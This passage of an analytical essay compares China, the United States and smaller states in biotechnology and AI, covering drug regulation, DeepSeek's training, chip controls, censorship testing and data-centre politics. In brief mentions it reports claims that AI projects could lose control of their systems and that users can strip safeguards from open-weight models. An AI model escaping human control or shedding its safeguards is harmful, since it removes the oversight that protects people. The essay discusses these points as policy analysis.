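State money helped some companies. Chinese governments invest through "guidance funds", which combine public and private money. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (June 2026) says that about 1,800 had been announced at their peak in 2021, with a combined target of over $1.5 trillion across all industries. One helped launch Lepu Biopharma, which in 2025 brought out a first-of-its-kind drug that carries a toxin directly to cancer cells. But NSCEB acknowledges that many of the funds fail because of cautious partners and illicit use of the money.

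The state may have done more to encourage new drugs as a customer. From 2018 it bought generic drugs in bulk for public hospitals, cutting prices by about half in the first round. This gave companies that had relied on generics a strong reason to develop new drugs.

China's large population makes it easier to find patients for clinical trials, but a large population is not enough to produce new drugs. India has even more people and is one of the world's biggest makers of generic drugs, yet it has produced far fewer new drugs than China. Indian courts have also slowed research while protecting patients. In 2013 the Supreme Court held up more than 150 approved trials after reports of deaths and poor consent, and companies moved some of their research elsewhere. Chinese companies have not faced similar delays from courts.

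Scientists returning from abroad brought skills that China lacked, and many worked for private companies. Wang Xiaodong, a biochemist who had made his career in Texas, co-founded BeiGene in Beijing in 2010 with John Oyler, an American entrepreneur. In 2019 its drug zanubrutinib became the first cancer drug discovered in China to be approved in the United States. The company later moved its legal home to Switzerland and changed its name to BeOne, so China did not keep full control of the company even though it had trained and attracted the people behind the drug.

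Foreign buyers became more important after investors lost interest in Chinese biotech shares in 2021, because a licensing deal could pay for a company's next drug.

American critics also cite theft as a cause. ITIF's *Comments to USITC Regarding State Support and Pricing Practices* (2026) gives the example of Yu Xue, a GlaxoSmithKline scientist who admitted in 2018 to passing company secrets to a Chinese firm partly funded by the government. Such cases are serious, but a few of them cannot account for China's thousands of drug candidates.

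The timing suggests that deregulation made China's other advantages more effective, although private investment and the number of returning scientists were growing in the same years. A democracy could copy most of this deregulation. Since 1991, Australia has let companies start many early trials with an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. In 2019, India adopted a 30-working-day limit for reviewing applications to test drugs discovered there. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the main American industry lobby, has called for faster drug development and better trial infrastructure (Wu 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'*).

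One-party rule probably helped the Chinese regulator push through its overhaul quickly. Companies that lost their applications had little chance of stopping the overhaul in court. The reform also fits Lind's account of smart authoritarianism, because the party loosened its control over drug companies while tightening it over politics. Biotechnology is therefore evidence against the stronger form of the king's dilemma, in which political repression must prevent innovation everywhere.

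Cure, an affiliate of an investment firm, surveyed 117 American biotech leaders in industry and universities, who rated cuts to US research funding a greater threat than Chinese competition. They put China ahead in clinical development and supply chains, the United States ahead in three other areas, including capital, and the two countries level in scientific discovery. 85 per cent expected any American lead to last ten years or less. Many respondents benefit from public research money, so they have an interest in calling funding cuts the greater threat. But their view is consistent with the US cancellation of mRNA projects, which no foreign competitor forced.

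### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing it on. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and any unintended changes could pass to the girls' children.

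He had recruited couples privately and used a forged ethics certificate. An American journalist found the trial in a public registry just before the announcement. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within a day, and the authorities stopped his research. A Shenzhen court tried him in a closed hearing and, in December 2019, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited baby had been born.

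The prosecutors used the law on unlicensed medicine because a 2003 guideline against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has punished the practice with up to seven years in prison. A State Council regulation that took effect in May 2026 tightened national supervision of hospital studies of new biomedical techniques.

The case shows how weak the checks on an ambitious researcher were, but not that Chinese leaders wanted such experiments. He Jiankui broke existing rules, and some American scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet. The government punished him quickly and harshly but never published a full investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which officials or hospital managers knew.

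The hospital route had already caused harm. In 2016 Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with cancer, died after paying a Beijing hospital for an unproven immune-cell treatment he had found through the search engine Baidu. He had described his experience online, and public anger led officials to stop hospitals from selling such treatments, though research could continue. Censors do not suppress every complaint, but Wei's family could not rely on a free press or an independent court to force the change.

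### Genetic data and consent

China and the United States now both restrict the movement of genetic data. Under Chinese rules from 2019, foreign organisations may not collect genetic material in China without a Chinese partner. Since 2023, China has also required a security review before the genome sequences of more than 500 people can be sent abroad. The United States has restricted transfers to China of genomic data on more than 100 Americans since April 2025.

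The restrictions may hurt Chinese researchers more. NSCEB cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's life science research depends on American biological datasets, and calls this dependence a major weakness. China has responded by building its own national collections.

People who give samples or join trials must also be free to refuse. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, an outsider can't assume that people who sign consent forms do so freely. In 2024 a genetics journal retracted 18 Chinese papers over concerns about consent. Several used DNA from minorities, and most concerned forensic genetics rather than drugs.

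*Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026), from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, announces a report, published on 23 November, alleging that weak ethical safeguards help make Chinese drug trials fast and cheap. It also reports that Chinese officials impeded FDA inspections at sites in Xinjiang and at military hospitals, where companies including Merck and Bristol Myers Squibb have run trials.

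The committee was created to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, so it is hardly neutral. Most Chinese trials also take place in neither setting. But blocked inspections matter even if every patient gave proper consent, because without inspections nobody outside China can confirm it. American companies share responsibility, since they chose hospitals that their own regulator could not freely inspect.

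### Washington's response

In April 2025 the NSCEB warned that the United States had three years to avoid falling behind. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years, according to BioSpace's *Amid Trade Tensions, Commission Warns China is 'Dangerously Close' to Overtaking US*. In a June 2026 analysis, the commission complained that China was carrying out its ideas faster than the United States, which still had no national biotechnology strategy. Congress had put $400 million into a network of shared factories, but none of the three announced was operating. China had announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants.

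Several of the Chinese entries are also plans rather than working facilities, so the comparison is not as unfavorable as it looks. An American commission has recommended the same policies for the United States, so they do not depend on one-party rule.

Congress found it easier to restrict dealings with China than to pay for the commission's programme. The BIOSECURE Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. It stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment and services from Chinese "companies of concern" and limits their dealings with contractors that use those suppliers for federal work. An earlier version named five companies, including the gene-sequencing company BGI. The final version leaves the government to draw up a list, which it had not published by late October 2026.

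The COINS Act, part of the same defence act, lets the Treasury restrict American investment abroad in five fields of sensitive technology, including AI and semiconductors, and add other fields. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal covers dangerous toxins and brain-computer interfaces as well as ordinary medicines and vaccines.

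| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | American investment in Chinese biotechs | Licensing a Chinese drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Law | Not covered | Not covered, since it concerns federal spending |
| Treasury proposal under the COINS Act | Comments due by 7 December | Mostly banned | Allowed if the Chinese company is paid in cash |
| BINSA bills in the House and Senate | Introduced in June and August | Subject to Treasury review | Some deals subject to Treasury review |

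The Treasury's proposal would still allow cash licensing with later royalties, the kind of deal that worries the NSCEB most. In a November report, the commission examined 57 licensing deals made since the start of 2023. *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim, 2026) summarises its argument that foreign companies now license drugs earlier in development, sometimes before any human trial, and that Chinese companies gain money and know-how they can put into the next drug. The commission fears that American patients could one day depend on a government able to withhold their medicines. It nevertheless called the proposal "a prudent step".

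The fear of being cut off has some basis. In October 2026 China proposed limits on exporting some biotechnology, including platforms for cell and gene therapy. But the commission infers China's aims partly from what happened in the car and chip industries. An American company that buys a licence early may also gain the right and knowledge to make the drug outside China, which would reduce the danger.

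Gerrish, a former American trade official, accepts that China's rise is a security threat but argues that the proposal would backfire. He writes that when American companies invest in Chinese start-ups, they bring experimental drugs into the American system and make it more likely that the drugs will be developed and manufactured in the United States. *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reports that investors worry blanket bans would discourage American entrepreneurs. By December, patient groups had joined drugmakers and investors in asking the government to narrow the plan, according to *Pharma, biotechs push back on Trump's investment regulation* (Owens, 2026).

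These groups have money or treatments at stake, but their objection is strong for ordinary medicines. Chinese companies could replace some American investment with money from elsewhere, and American patients might wait longer for the drugs. Large drugmakers could still buy licences with cash under the ban, but smaller investors would lose the "NewCo" model, in which they set up a company outside China to develop a Chinese drug and give the Chinese developer a stake in it.

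The House committee went further and asked the FDA to restrict its use of Chinese trial data and to ban all data from Xinjiang and military hospitals. The ban is clearly justified because inspectors cannot verify those results. Restricting Chinese data more generally would force companies to repeat sound trials on American patients, much as China made foreign companies repeat trials on Chinese patients before its reforms.

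## Chinese language models: what party rule adds and what it costs

Many investors discovered China's language models in a single week in January 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. On maths and programming tests it came close to o1, the leading model of this kind from the American company OpenAI, and anyone could download it for free. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected.

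### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

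If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many computing operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training R1 took a total of 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

To teach the model to reason, DeepSeek had it answer each maths or programming problem several times and used a program to check the answers. Training then pushed the model towards answers that scored better than the others in their group. The size of the push for answer i depended on its "advantage",

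Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward for each answer. Comparing the answers with one another saved DeepSeek from training a second large model to judge them. In an early version, which learned to reason without any worked solutions written by people, accuracy on a hard American maths contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

DeepSeek said the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million and took about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American limits on exports to China, but the United States banned its sale there in October 2023.

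Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it out of his fund's profits. The Chinese state had not picked it as a national champion. R1 is therefore better evidence that party rule left room for a talented private company than that state planning works, although state universities had trained most of DeepSeek's engineers.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

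Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, and a model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between the two. R1 scored 139.3 on the index, between the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini had reached in September 2024 and the 142.7 that the full o1 had reached that December.

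From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months to match a score that an American model had already reached. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. A newer comparison by Epoch AI covers "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

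Other estimates of the lag for 2026 are similar. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a figure based only on tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, first published in The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The writer Dan Wang gives a slightly longer lag in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

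| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | The same, on cyberattack tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | Best Chinese and best American models | October 2026 | 3 to 6 |
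| Dan Wang | Leading Chinese and American companies | November 2026 | 6 to 9 |

The gap between American and Chinese models looks much larger on some tests than on others. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company's own results showed K3 beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. A week later, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 had scored 32.2 per cent in British and American government tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2. Companies choose which results to publish and can train their models for well-known tests, so the government figures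 deserve more weight on cyberattack ability. Moonshot's models also improved quickly. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three new cyberattack tests as a model Anthropic had released in June.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. After September 2024 the frontier rose by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-month lag would equal about five points. In 2026 the open-weight models were eight points behind, which suggests that the frontier had begun to rise faster.

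### Open release and distillation

Publishing a model's parameters speeds up the whole Chinese industry, because each company can build on the others' work. Moonshot's K2, for example, used an architecture very similar to that of DeepSeek's V3. American companies can study the same models, but the leading ones publish much less. Open release also wins foreign customers, who can run a Chinese model on their own computers without sending data to China. Parekh notes that Chinese models led in tokens used on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models.

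Chinese developers also learn from closed American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves them much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Distillation helps a company stay close behind the leader more than it helps the company take the lead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers believe the two companies now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The DeepSeek researchers thought the lag could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another Beijing company, missed its November date for a new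 flagship model partly because of these safeguards. Z.AI instead released a smaller model, which it says matches models three or four times the size. The reports of delay come from unnamed insiders, but they are consistent with one another. They suggest that China's recent speed depended partly on access to American models.

### Chips

American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but the policy has wavered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce four months later. Chinese companies also found ways round the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. After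 the United States cracked down on smuggling, companies turned to renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which was legal.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of the department's measure of processing power, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on more than twice as many chips of similar power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely.

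Moonshot is badly exposed because it relied on foreign data centres for most of its Nvidia chips. If it loses access altogether, it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more.

Beijing has made the shortage worse by blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. In this way, party rule holds back China's own AI companies. There is still a good argument for the policy, because Washington has shown that it can cut off supply at short notice, and captive customers give Huawei the money and experience to improve. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's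 *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the latest American restrictions give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's chips also need fast memory, which China makes only in small quantities. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to extend its lead in computing power per unit of memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites the shortage in arguing against relaxing the export controls. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, an older type, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

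### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so they counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much power the machines inside could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips it had probably installed.

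They concluded that three buildings at Horinger were running about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so together the chips match roughly 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

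Both the quality and the number of chips matter. Nvidia's recent chips each have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. If Huawei could replace every chip at Horinger with one of these, the site would have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, still only a quarter of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

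National figures also show an American lead. Dan Wang puts American AI computing capacity at about seven times China's, while Segal's figures for May 2025 give a ratio of about five. China can build data centres but lacks good chips for them, so the American lead is much smaller when data centres of all kinds are counted. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026 and count more than 24 in China.

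Most of this chip shortage comes from American policy and the difficulty of making advanced chips, so party rule explains at most part of the lag in Chinese models. A democratic China would also be short of chips under the same American controls, though Washington might not have imposed those controls on a democracy.

### Electricity and the votes on data centres

China's clearest advantage is electricity. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, according to Dan Wang, while the United States has added about 200. Tian and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. American data centres often have to wait for grid connections. The International Energy Agency estimates that building a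 transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China.

These totals overstate what China can offer AI companies. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which produce less electricity over a year than the same capacity in gas or nuclear plants. China also has far more people and heavy industry to supply, and it generates less electricity per person than the United States. Its AI companies are not short of power at present. The buildings in use at Horinger need about 170 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what China adds in a year.

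Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts of data centre in 12 months. American companies can also build quickly. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. The two countries may differ more in what happens when local people object. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

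Satellite images show that whole villages at Horinger disappeared to make way for data centres. The residents had no comparable vote. Democratic consent slows construction in some places, but it gives the people who would live beside the data centres a say in whether they are built. The votes have not yet ended the United States' lead, because companies can build in other towns. They could matter more by the end of the decade if the opposition spreads and China gets better chips.

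### Talent and money

The American lead in chips also attracts people. Dan Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. DeepSeek has done excellent work with engineers who stayed in China, but the November chip rule has hurt morale there. One researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up training AI models.

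The 2026 AI Index puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, up from $109 billion in 2024. American developers also earn much more from their models than Chinese developers do, and can spend the income on chips and salaries. In China, the crackdown that began with Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, still discourages entrepreneurs. The United States has about a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and China has none. Party rule probably explains some of this difference, as does a weak economy with high unemployment and low consumer spending. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 despite the crackdown, but the state has since invested in the company and limited travel by AI researchers.

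### What a Chinese developer must do before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship. Under rules in force since August 2023, the chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages its image. The company registers its algorithm, carries out a security assessment and sends the results to the agency's provincial office, which runs its own tests before the national office decides.

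A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national one, requires the company to sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and write banks of test questions covering 31 risks, which include discrimination and breaches of privacy as well as political offences.

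| Type of question | Smallest question bank | Pass mark for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about the country.

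By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons officials did not fully explain, and that approval took months. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad, so the process delays public launches more than it delays the development of better models. It probably burdens small companies most.

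### How much the models censor, and what it costs

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each many times because a model can answer the same question differently. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate.

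Censorship could enter a model because the Chinese internet it learns from is already censored, or because the developer trains it to avoid certain subjects. If censored training data were the main cause, a model should censor much more in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question made less difference than the country the model came from, which suggests that developers' choices account for much of the censorship.

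Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI models, used a harder set of 1,360 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. R1 refused about 85 per cent of them. The two refusal rates are not directly comparable, because Promptfoo wrote its questions to provoke censorship.

There is little sign that censorship makes the models worse at other things. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored subjects, and published a version that answers questions about them. Its scores in maths and reasoning stayed about the same. If censorship had seriously damaged R1's general ability, removing it might have raised those scores. The experiment is not conclusive, because later training may not undo harm from earlier training, and Perplexity was testing its own product.

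A study by the American security company CrowdStrike did find harm outside politics. The company asked R1 to write computer programs and found serious security flaws in 19 per cent of them. When it told R1 the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, and it does not think DeepSeek intended the flaws. It guesses that training the model to react negatively to certain words had side effects on its code. The harm seems to be confined to requests that contain such words, so it does little to explain why Chinese models trail American ones.

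Censorship probably harms Chinese users more than it harms Chinese developers. A foreign company can download R1 and retrain it, but most people in China use the registered service and get the answers that officials have approved.

### Use and public attitudes

Estimates of how many people use AI in China differ widely. Microsoft puts the share at 15.4 per cent, about half the latest American figure. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said that AI products had more than 500 million users there in June 2026, which would be over a third of the whole population. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users. Microsoft's estimate is earlier, and it is probably too low for China because it relies on Windows data. China and America may now be close in the share of people who use AI at all.

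AI's contribution to each economy is harder to compare. The Chinese government has pushed AI in manufacturing, and in August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent use of new AI devices and software agents by 2027. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times the American number. But many of those robots do repetitive work without advanced AI, and China has much more manufacturing to automate than the United States. Ding's argument about the spread of technology implies that use across the economy should matter more than a lead of a few months in models, but neither country has yet shown a clear advantage in such use.

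Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Dan Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents said they were optimistic, more than double the American share. He thinks American AI companies have frightened the public with talk of lost jobs and even human extinction, while the Chinese government has avoided such talk. Censorship may also keep bad news about AI from Chinese readers, and people in China may be careful about what they say in surveys. But the political system does not seem to explain the whole difference. In a 2024 survey, 80 per cent of people in Indonesia, which holds competitive elections, thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83 per cent in China and 39 per cent in the United States.

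### Gardels on who can control AI

In *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026), Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage in governing AI, which is what he means by "rule". He says that power in the West has become easy to win but hard to use. Scientists, the Pope and company heads all warn about AI, but nobody has the authority to act on the warnings. Legislators are slow, people suspect company heads of wanting to shut out competitors, and the American president calls the worries a hoax. In Gardels's view, open societies can at most hope that the companies slow down by themselves.

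Gardels expects the Chinese Communist Party to stop any AI system that threatens its hold on power. As evidence, he quotes a list of AI dangers that Chen published in September 2026, which covers cyberattacks, espionage, military conflict, and threats to political and ideological security.

Gardels is right that the party can act without building a consensus, but the list also shows that the party puts its own safety first. A government that makes AI safe for itself may leave its citizens exposed to surveillance, or to mistakes that nobody dares to report. The ability to act quickly did not help Soviet genetics or get third vaccine doses to old people in China before December 2022.

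His picture of the two countries is also too simple. The American government can move quickly when it wants to. Its November chip rule took effect on the day the government published it, and the public could comment only afterwards. China has let its companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models in the world. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. By allowing their release, the party has given up control over what people abroad do with models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if it controls what chatbots tell people in China.

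### Why Dan Wang changed his mind

By November 2026, Dan Wang had moved away from his earlier view that China was better placed to win in the long run. He had thought that if China solved its one great weakness, computing power, it would have the advantage in almost everything else, including electricity, the number of researchers and the effort to use AI throughout the economy. But the gap in computing power was widening, and he thought Chinese chips would need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. Chinese companies also had to cope with Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips, a weak economy and the fear that the state could do to them what it had done to Jack Ma.

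Only some of these weaknesses come from party rule. American controls and the difficulty of chipmaking account for most of the first, while Beijing is responsible for the limits on Nvidia chips and the fear of the state. If China learned to make good chips, or Washington relaxed its controls, the largest weakness on Wang's list would shrink and his old view would look plausible again. Wang does not treat an American victory as certain, and argues that Americans must first overcome their fear of AI.

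### What a Chinese lead would mean

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises his argument, from an essay on how fast companies should develop AI. Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party might lose control of their systems, because they would take risks that he says American companies are working to prevent. If they kept control, he warns, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-guided drones. He concludes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

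Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them, so the argument should be examined closely but not dismissed. The worry about domination rests partly on the lack of checks on China's leaders, since outsiders would have few ways to restrain them if they gained a decisive military advantage.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines the lead. A country can be ahead in models, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or energy, and different countries can be ahead in each. To field drones, a country with a better model still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard thinks the lead that counts is a specific difference in capability that the other side cannot counter and that lasts long enough to use. His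 example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because it warns that AI may escape human control yet assumes that China's systems will obey the government that owns them. The charge is only partly fair, since Amodei lists loss of control as the first danger and domination as what might follow if China avoids it. Bauschard's other warning is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might act first, against Taiwan or by trying to disrupt American AI companies. A large American lead could then cause the conflict that Amodei wants it to prevent.

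Amodei's advice that companies slow down by no more than their lead also depends on defining and measuring that lead. Estimates for late 2026 range from three to nine months, but they compare only models and leave out factories and power stations, where China may already be ahead.

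## The United Arab Emirates, Russia and South Korea: three smaller states

Three smaller states offer a better test of how much a state's political system matters than China and the United States alone. The United Arab Emirates and Russia are about equally authoritarian by V-Dem's scores, but American companies are helping to build data centres in the Emirates, while American sanctions keep chips out of Russia. South Korea, a democracy, buys American chips freely, and its government distributes them to companies it selects.

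### Falcon and G42

The Emirates have about 11 million people, most of them foreigners, and a great deal of oil money. In 2017 the government appointed the world's first minister for AI. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, released its first Falcon language models in 2023. The largest had 180 billion parameters and for a while topped a popular ranking of models that anyone could download. According to The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*, a 2024 commentary, Falcon equalled or beat models from Meta and Google's parent company on several measures.

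Falcon lost that position. The institute turned to smaller models that run on modest hardware. Falcon-H1, from May 2025, has at most 34 billion parameters, and a reasoning model released in January 2026 has seven billion. In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry said that a Korean model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and called it the best model from any country except the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). If that is right, no Emirati or Russian model on the index had scored higher.

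The UAE's main AI company is G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs the company, and an Emirati sovereign wealth fund backs it. In September 2025 G42 and a state university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. American officials had worried that G42, which had close ties to Chinese companies, might let American technology reach China. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and accepted security terms that the two companies had negotiated with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The American government thus gained influence over another state's leading AI company through a private American investor.

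### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 would build the campus with American partners, starting with one gigawatt of capacity and growing to five. Five gigawatts is about 30 times what the buildings in use at Horinger need. OpenAI is the best-known partner in the first phase, called Stargate UAE.

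The Strategist's commentary credits authoritarian government for much of the UAE's progress. The state can direct its investment funds and companies towards AI, and it has let companies train models on anonymised hospital records that Western firms would struggle to get. The commentary concludes that a democracy could not copy this approach. Falcon is weak evidence that access to such data helps, because its developers trained it mostly on public web text.

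The commentary also says that the Emirates had unrestricted access to chips, which was wrong even in 2024. American rules had required a licence to export advanced AI chips there since October 2023, so the Emirati government could approve the land, power and money quickly but needed American approval for the chips. According to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the United States gave broad permission for large purchases only in July 2026, 14 months after the ceremony and after the Emirates had helped it in its war with Iran.

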